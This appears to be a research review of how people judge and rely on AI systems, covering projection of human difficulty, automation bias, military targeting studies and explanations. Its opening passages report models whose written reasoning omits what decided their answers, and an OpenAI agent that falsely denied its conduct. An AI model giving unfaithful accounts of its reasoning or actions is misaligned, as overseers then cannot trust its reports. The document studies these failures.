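Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined the internal workings of a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, presumably from explanations written by people.

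Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows that traces are worthless. Schneier and Sanders note that asking a model to work through a problem step by step was among the most effective ways of improving early language models. The written steps must therefore contribute something to the answer, at least on problems that the model can't solve in one go. But a trace can still omit a consideration that decided the answer. It can also include a reason that played no part. A system might propose turning the northern aircraft because the other is about to descend, even though the descent didn't affect its proposal. Correcting the system about the descent may then leave the proposal unchanged.

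A model's reports about its own conduct need checking for the same reason, and records of what the system did are better evidence than its own account. The OpenAI agent's denial was found to be false, but an investigator who had only that denial would have been misled.

### How much people and machines have in common

The comparison so far may have overstated how well people reason. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) review 363 articles to support the case that human and artificial cognition are very much alike. They argue that both rely more on statistical processing, association and approximation than on perfect logic, and that both suffer from biases, distorted memories and opaque decisions. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they recombine words without understanding them. Tremblay and colleagues reply that these critics compare the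 machine with an idealised person who reasons far better than real people do.

Tremblay and colleagues agree with Korteling and colleagues on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both groups emphasise human bias and accept that people and machines differ in embodiment, intentions and conscious experience. Tremblay and colleagues also take up the earlier paper's call for people to understand AI better. Their main disagreement is about inference. Korteling and colleagues expect different hardware to produce different thinking, while Tremblay and colleagues see comparable processes in people and machines.

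Schneier and Sanders write that models organise their work much as people do and can simulate the opinions of particular groups. Thousands of agents left to chat with each other settled into echo chambers. Schneier and Sanders suggest that this human-like behaviour may be "more nurture than nature", since developers design AI with people in mind and train it on human feedback. They conclude that much of what managers know about people also applies to agents. For example, when Anthropic built a research system in which one agent directs others, it found that the lead agent had to give each worker a clear objective, a description of the expected output, guidance on tools, and boundaries, which is also standard advice for managing people.

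The case that AI and human reasoning are similar is strongest for the reasons each gives. Korteling and colleagues observe that people have little access to how their thoughts arise and often invent explanations afterwards. They ask whether an honest black box might be more trustworthy than one that confabulates. People who explain a decision badly are therefore not so different from a model whose trace omits a hint it used. One difference is that a person who describes carrying the one has usually learned to add that way, whereas the model's explanation and its method developed separately.

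The contrast with human colleagues is weaker for instructions. People are also sensitive to wording and cut corners to meet deadlines, so the textbook advice about objectives and boundaries should help with both people and AI agents. But setting boundaries depends on foreseeing what someone might do. A manager can leave most boundaries unstated with colleagues, because shared training and the risk of losing a job rule out many actions. An agent has no job to lose, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic arose where the people involved had not foreseen what the model would do.

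Jagged performance, meaning strength on some tasks and weakness on others, is a more convincing difference between AI and human colleagues. Two systems that both work by association and approximation can still fail on different tasks if they learned from and practised on different things. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that AI mistakes can be "truly bizarre", which seriously weakens their recommendation that managers rely on their experience with people. That experience helps managers organise an agent's work but is a poor guide to the errors it will make.

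Copies of an AI model share its errors, and this difference from human colleagues would remain even if the model reasoned exactly like an experienced controller. Installing it at every desk would mean consulting the same controller each time, so any misunderstanding it had would affect every sector that used it.

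## How people predict what an AI can do

Jagged performance would matter less if users knew where a system was weak. Usually they have to guess from a few cases how it will do on the next one. People make such guesses about each other all the time, and researchers have tested whether they guess about AI in the same way.

### From one result to an expectation

An air traffic controller who sees a system keep five aircraft apart in a thunderstorm concludes that it is very capable. She therefore expects it to handle two in clear weather, which she would find much easier.

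Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) model this inference in *Human Learning about AI*. In their model, the user believes that an agent has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. As tasks get harder, an able agent's success rate falls more slowly than a weak agent's. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Examiners use models of this kind to score standardised tests.

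The mistake comes from the measure of difficulty. The user knows how hard a task is for people but not how hard it is for the AI, so she perceives a mixture of the two:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

If λ is 0, she correctly judges how hard tasks are for the AI, and if it is 1, she assumes they are as hard for the AI as for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. They consider it understandable, because an AI's performance is hard to predict and people naturally fall back on what they know about other people. Developers also encourage it by making AI products seem human.

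Projection can lead people to miss an AI system's errors. In a hypothetical example, a controller has a colleague who handles hard conflicts well and gets 98 of 100 easy ones right. She sees an AI system handle the hard conflicts equally well and expects it to match her colleague on the easy ones, so she sees little reason to keep checking them and stops. The system gets only 80 of 100 right, and she misses 20 errors where she expected 2. Checking 20 of the easy cases would have revealed four errors on average, with about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

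### Guessing one answer from another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

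For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate at all, so the researchers favoured pairs that looked related in later rounds. Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. A small language model trained on the data could also predict the revisions. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time.

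The researchers used this trained predictor to stand in for users and measured how well eight language models matched what people would expect of them. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong. For a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, below the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392. That gap is small, and all eight models are now old.

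Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can make more mistakes because its user expects too much of it. One model can do only arithmetic. A more advanced model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus. A user asks the first model only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She assumes the advanced model can do all mathematics and asks it all three kinds of question. If she asks equal numbers of each, it gets a third of them wrong.

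There is much less evidence that people predict each other better. In a side experiment on chemistry and logic questions, participants made the same kind of prediction without knowing whether the answers came from a person or a language model. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. The experiment used 585 pairs of questions, and the human answers came from only 15 people.

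### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their model with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used answered 82% of the questions correctly, and the adults answered 67% correctly. But ChatGPT got about 20% wrong at every level of difficulty, including the questions that nearly every adult could answer.

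In one experiment, 911 paid participants predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 others predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person. On average, people expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. ChatGPT did worse than they expected on easy questions and better on hard ones. As questions got harder, expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as expectations of a person, partly because people thought machines were better at mathematics in general.

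Participants also revised their expectations as the model predicts, though projection was weaker for failures than for successes. After seeing ChatGPT succeed, they raised their estimate for another question by about 1.6 points more for every 10 points of difficulty in the question it had answered. After seeing it fail, they lowered their estimate by 0.8 points less for every 10 points of difficulty.

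ChatGPT's 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models, which would presumably get nearly all of these questions right. But the experiment measured a habit of the people making predictions, and that habit can mislead them whenever what is hard for an AI differs from what is hard for them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which used easy and difficult versions of 12 types of task, also found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks.

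Projection can also discourage people from using a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. For example, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one would be an understandable mistake, but advice on baby food would be a strange one.

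Among parents who saw the strange mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably be a poor adviser on everything else, but most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

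### Predicting choices that have no right answer

A controller predicting which of several safe turns a system will propose has to guess the system's priorities, because there is no single correct answer as there is to a mathematics question. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied this kind of guess with small economic decisions. In the experiment, 300 people made nine decisions for themselves and then predicted what an AI chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for predictions close to its average choice. The pattern appeared in six of the nine problems.

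| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of winning 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
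| A number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 means predicting the human average and 1 means predicting the AI's. The AI was more cautious than people in one bet and bolder in the other, so participants couldn't have corrected their predictions by assuming it was always more cautious.

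Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. For each extra token they bet or gave away, they predicted the AI would bet or give away a third to a half of a token more. More generous participants expected more generosity from the AI even in a problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating answers they remembered giving.

In a follow-up, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. They projected their own preferences slightly more strongly than the first group had, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Assuming that others are like us works fairly well with people because, on average, they are, but it led to large errors when the first group applied it to the AI.

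He and colleagues also show that a user who underestimates the gap between the AI's choices and her own can be worse off when the AI improves. Suppose she loses the square of the gap if she delegates, but perceives only half the gap. She loses 1 if she acts on a rule of thumb, and studying the problem properly would be worse for her. If the true gap is 2.1, she thinks it is 1.05 and expects to lose about 1.1 by delegating, so she keeps to her rule of thumb. If developers then reduce the gap to 1.9, she thinks it is 0.95 and expects to lose about 0.9, so she delegates and loses 3.61 instead of 1.

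Newer models may make choices closer to those people expect, and people's predictions were already closer to the choices of some smaller models. People's tendency to project their own preferences onto an AI is likely to last longer than this mismatch. Two users with different priorities will expect different things of the same AI, and if it treats both alike, at least one must be wrong.

### One impression of the whole system

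Many AI systems now do very different jobs through a single interface. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to a simulated AI, whose accuracy the researchers had fixed at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

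Participants carried their impressions from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task believing the AI was 90% accurate would start the next with an estimate about 6 points higher than someone who finished at 70%. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational. This seems too strict, because a system that does one job well is somewhat more likely to do another well, and participants could not know that the researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task.

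There is stronger evidence that people learned too slowly within a task. Before it began, participants said what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. The researchers used these responses to estimate how much evidence each starting belief was worth. They then calculated how far each new result should move that belief under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Someone who starts at 70%, and whose belief is worth ten earlier observations, should drop to about 64% after one wrong answer. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required given their own advance responses.

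An earlier Delft experiment tested whether an AI's errors in one area affect whether people delegate to it in another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants had a simple rule for one crop but had to work out how to predict the other, which was much harder. They could leave either prediction to an AI. If the crops are unrelated, the AI's mistakes on one should not affect whether someone trusts it with the other.

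Errors on one crop did affect how many predictions people left to the AI on the other, but in both directions. When the AI made the best possible predictions for the easy crop but systematic errors on the hard one, people left fewer easy predictions to it, as they would if they formed a single judgement of its ability. When it was excellent on the hard crop but made errors on the easy one, people left more of the hard predictions to it. Dreyfuss and Raux's model implies the opposite, since a failure on an easy task should lower people's opinion of the AI on every task. Perhaps people who saw the AI fail at what they did well came to regard it as a specialist in the rest. If so, a user who knows one area well may judge the range of an AI's abilities better than someone who knows neither area.

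### Why an average score can mislead

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that even a perfectly rational user who ignores her own impressions and relies on a system's published accuracy can still misjudge what it can do. In his model, the AI's knowledge covers scattered points, and it fills in answers between them from the nearest ones. These answers are less reliable where the points are farther apart.

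Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. Their average length is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate at most 6 metres, she would wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

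In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the answers at random points, with an average of λ points per unit of length (this λ is unrelated to the one for projection). The error at a point x, in a gap between two of these points a and b, is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). It is zero at either end and greatest in the middle, and it averages one-sixth of the gap's length. The average gap length is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. The user's expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the average error on a test that gives every gap equal weight.

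Improving the AI makes these errors smaller but does not change the unevenness. If developers double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the user still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. This may be why users of a much improved system are still surprised by its failures.

Whether the error doubles depends on how testers choose the questions. If they sample questions the way users come across tasks, long gaps get their proper weight and the test's average is accurate. But a user still can't tell from the average whether her task falls in a long gap or a short one. If she knew, she could use the AI for tasks in the short gaps and do the rest herself, which would make even a mediocre system worth having.

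### Whether experience corrects the mistake

Gans expects users to learn slowly where a system is reliable. When tasks differ in many ways, or reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks, users can infer little from one result about how the system will do on other tasks. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI that was strong in one ability to be strong in others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

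General experience with AI doesn't seem to help much. In the study by He and colleagues, people who used AI at least two days a week predicted its choices no more accurately than those who used it less, and projected their own preferences onto it about as much. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show how any one person's predictions changed with experience. Using a chatbot to write emails may also teach someone little about how it gambles.

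Direct feedback on the task is more promising. In a study by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the harder problems. At the end, participants chose whether a person or the AI would do ten more problems of each kind.

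Feedback led most participants to the best policy, whether or not the AI was made to seem human. When it had a name, a human-like logo and a typing effect, 55% of participants chose the best policy and 34% gave it everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it everything.

The groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave the AI everything but did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realised which problems were harder for people, so they labelled the problems by school level for the smaller groups.

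The 2026 experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, conflicts more directly with human projection. In it, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

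More errors reduced the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The type of diagram the tool got wrong mattered much less. People who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a questionnaire, however, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones did.

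Anthis and colleagues suggest that how people react to uneven performance depends on whether it matches their expectations and how clearly they can see the pattern. A calculator is excellent at arithmetic and useless for anything else, but this doesn't bother people because they already know it. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people could easily see the pattern because the errors were all at one end of the range and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. The chatbot's strange mistakes in the parenting study had no such order.

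This could explain much of the disagreement between the findings, though nobody has yet tested it by varying how easy the pattern is to learn. Another reason may be that Anthis and colleagues looked only at the effect of errors, and Dreyfuss and Raux had found that projection was weaker after failures than after successes. Neither explanation is very reassuring about the controller who stopped checking easy conflicts. The system's successes on hard cases misled her, and she couldn't see the pattern of its errors because she wasn't looking at the cases where they occurred.

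Participants in the mathematics and three-task experiments learned after every problem whether the answer was right. At work, people often get this feedback only if they check. Dreyfuss and Raux show that someone who gives an AI no work can remain pessimistic about it indefinitely, because she never sees its results. A user who delegates without checking can stay overconfident for much the same reason, at least until an error causes an incident.

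## Judging the AI's advice and the reasons it gives

A controller who sees each proposed turn before it goes to the pilot can judge the advice itself as well as the system's general ability. Suppose she plans to have the southern aircraft descend, but the system proposes a right turn for the northern one. The reason given is that other traffic will soon fill the lower altitude, and the stated confidence is 90%. She compares the turn with her own plan, considers whether the reason is true and important enough to change her mind, and decides how far to trust the 90% figure. Then she accepts, changes or rejects the turn.

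She can go wrong at each step. Her own plan may be worse than the system's. The stated reason may have played no part in producing the proposal, a problem that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) documents in language models. The 90% figure may not match how often the system is right. Most experiments record only the outcome of this process: whether people follow the advice and, if there is a correct answer, whether they should have.

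### Two errors and how researchers count them

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output when one should have questioned it, while algorithm aversion means rejecting output one should have used. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a user fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an air traffic controller misses a conflict because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong guidance, as when a controller approves a recommended turn into the path of a third aircraft.

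Their example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Some researchers measure algorithm aversion by counting how often people reject a machine's correct advice. Others give people the same kind of advice from a machine or from a human expert and compare how often they follow it. Someone who ignores all advice looks averse to algorithms on the first measure but not on the second. Automation bias has the same ambiguity, because someone who believes every adviser will accept a machine's mistakes even if they trust machines no more than people. The two main military experiments used different measures, which explains part of their apparent disagreement.

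### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians came from an earlier sample of 9,000 and, like the cadets, were university-educated and in their late teens or twenties.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and then kept or changed their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone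 extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues counted the two errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer. Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation counted as automation bias, which occurred in 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the civilians'. Those trials include many in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this error. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rate was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

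The study counted a response as algorithm aversion when a participant kept their answer even though the AI correctly recommended the other one. The reported rates were 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias in both groups. Both figures are doubtful because the averse responses seem to include those of people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easy trials should have included AI advice. The analysis contains 516, although the AI should have disagreed with the cadet's first answer in only about half of them.

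Cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% of the time after advice from a human analyst. For civilians, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so neither group clearly preferred one kind of adviser. Cadets changed their answer more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), but the adviser's testing record made almost no difference to civilians.

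Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the cadets' better results. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military technology, and the cadets were both more excited about AI than the civilians and more worried about its dangers. But the groups also differed in ways that had nothing to do with military education. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, which gave the civilians more reason to take advice. The civilians also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training was the cause.

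### Israeli personnel approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers replicated an AI system that the military uses in targeting, including its interface, and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer to AI intelligence because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because they worry about the AI's limitations and about who would answer for its errors.

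Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's three researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprints the paper's abstract, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data for each strike.

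Detail may have this effect because people assume a human expert has reasons they haven't heard. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites research finding that people are averse to AI partly because they believe it is easier to understand how a person reaches a recommendation. For example, an officer may assume that an intelligence analyst had grounds for naming a building, but need to see the grounds when the same claim comes from software.

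Shereshevsky points out that legal scholars often assume, without evidence, that commanders will rubber-stamp whatever targets an AI recommends. The experiments count against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. They can't rule out rubber-stamping in general, because there would also be no gap if commanders approved nearly everything from both sources. A strike decision also has no established right answer, so approving fewer of the AI's strikes might mean sensible caution or the loss of a useful warning. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", but the gap's disappearance shows only that participants came to treat the two sources alike. To find out whether the details also helped participants catch mistakes, researchers would have to include strikes for which the AI had picked the wrong target.

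Conditions in war may also produce different behaviour. Another reader of Schneier's post contrasted the finding with reports that Israeli operators approved recommendations from Lavender, a system used in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Even so, the volume of recommendations puts pressure on operators. Shereshevsky argues that AI could greatly increase lawful destruction, using the illustration that human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. These figures also imply less time to examine each recommendation. Shereshevsky treats the study as a single result with clear limitations.

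### What officers say would earn their trust

Officers more senior than West Point's cadets will decide how armies use such systems. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against a comparable opponent. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed, and who regulated it. After each description, the officer rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. He could isolate a feature's influence by comparing the ratings of descriptions with and without it.

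Precision had a large effect on officers' trust, which averaged 0.70 for maximum precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.59 for moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. Their trust rose when people kept some control, when the AI spared civilians and soldiers, when it contributed more to the mission and when international rules governed it.

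*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows earlier human factors research in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Lushenko's survey measured only trust. His descriptions also gave officers the facts they would most want to know, such as the AI's precision and the number of civilian deaths, which an officer who receives a recommendation during a crisis has to estimate. The survey is therefore better evidence of what officers want from AI than of how well they would recognise whether an AI provides it.

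### Why the results point in different directions

The most obvious difference between the studies is the stakes. Israeli participants became more averse to AI as collateral damage increased, and the American officers trusted AI less for strikes than for intelligence. In the aircraft exercise, where a wrong answer had no consequences, participants treated AI and human advisers much the same. This fits the common finding that people are reluctant to rely on machines for high-stakes decisions.

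Whether participants could see the answer for themselves matters too. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could check the wings and tail. In experiments reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The researchers thought that participants were confident enough in what they had perceived directly. People may have had no use for the advice, which is different from both automation bias and a considered rejection of the machine. A commander who approves a strike from a headquarters cannot see the target directly and depends on whoever supplies the intelligence.

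The AI's error rate is easy to overlook because experimenters choose it. In the aircraft exercise, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so anyone who could read the silhouettes would have done best to ignore it. Real systems are usually much more accurate, and people become less careful with them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports a similar finding from the Wharton business school, that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. An exercise in which half the advice is wrong probably understates how often people would accept the rare mistakes of a good system.

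Training may make people less likely to accept wrong advice without changing how often they reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues expected the cadets to reject correct advice less often than civilians, but found no difference. The doubts about how they counted those rejections make this result weak. The idea is still plausible, because teaching officers to question a machine's output gives them no practice in recognising when it is right and they are wrong.

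### Choosing an adviser by its decisions or its reasons

People can like an adviser's reasons and dislike its conclusion, or the reverse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied the two separately with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting one value against another, along with replies from three AI advisers.

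In one dilemma, someone must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The replies below were for a participant who cares more about other people than about achievement.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows the friend you care |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation |
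| Matches reasons only | Stay at home and prepare | Looking after a friendship includes not overextending yourself |

Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that matched only their reasons, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their reasons and their decision, and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. People apparently wanted an adviser that started from what they cared about and told them something they had not already concluded.

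The preference faded when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job applicants. Among participants who chose an adviser, the one that matched both their decision and their reasons now had a small lead over the one that matched only their reasons, but the lead was not statistically significant. When the AI would act without review, each of the three advisers got about a third of the choices. Participants declined all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser and in 38% when it would act for them in the same situations. Those who held their values more strongly were more likely to refuse an adviser for consulting and drafting.

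The questionnaire limits what these choices can show. It showed that a participant generally ranked friendship above achievement, but not that they would have gone to this party, so some who chose the adviser that "disagreed" with them may have preferred its recommendation all along. The change between the two parts of the study could also have come from the new tasks, since participants saw the advisers' replies to the dilemmas but had to imagine how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

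If people do favour advisers that appeal to their values, an AI that states those values could get them to consider a recommendation they would otherwise reject. This is useful when the recommendation is good, but the study can't show whether participants would have noticed a bad one, because its dilemmas had no correct answers.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had left out an essential step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

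| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of the omissions. The true detection rate for omissions may be even lower, because 15.5% of readers also reported errors in reasoning that was sound. Omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning of six models the researchers examined. A trace that leaves out the hint that decided an answer, like those in Anthropic's experiment, has this flaw, and the reader has to notice that the hint is missing.

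Park and colleagues found a close correlation (0.82) between agreeing with a model's verdict and trusting the model. They conclude that people trust a model when they agree with it, whatever the quality of its reasoning. But trust fell by almost a third when the reasoning contained an invented detail, so many readers did respond to the reasoning. The correlation could also arise because people who found a mistake in the reasoning then doubted the verdict.

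Wrong answers are harder to catch when the reasoning behind them has no visible flaw. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and could follow the explanations but rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

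| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. A score of zero would mean they accepted both equally often.

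People who saw the full reasoning trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted many more of the right ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read the two-sided explanation. These results don't support the abstract, which credits only the two-sided explanation with improving people's judgement and calls reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative". That description better fits the argument for the answer, which increased acceptance of both wrong and right answers, though only by about 4 points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so even the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers after a two-sided explanation could be chance.

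Participants' helpfulness ratings were a poor measure of how much an explanation helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time and the full trace 57% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct.

### When persuasion improves the result

An explanation that makes people accept more of everything can still improve their results if the AI is usually right. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *h* the share of right answers the user accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers she accepts. Then:

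share of answers she judges correctly = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the AI was right half the time. People judged its answers correctly 60% of the time after reading a two-sided explanation and 58% of the time after reading only an argument for the answer. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have judged 66% of its answers correctly with the two-sided explanation and 71% with the one-sided argument, compared with 90% if they had simply accepted every answer.

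A rise in accuracy after an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the user has become a better judge. It may mean only that she now agrees more often with a good system. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone choosing films can safely follow a system that is right nine times in ten. An air traffic controller who rejects a good turn may waste some fuel and a few seconds, but accepting a bad one may bring two aircraft too close together, so she needs to lower *f* even if *h* also falls.

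### Stated confidence

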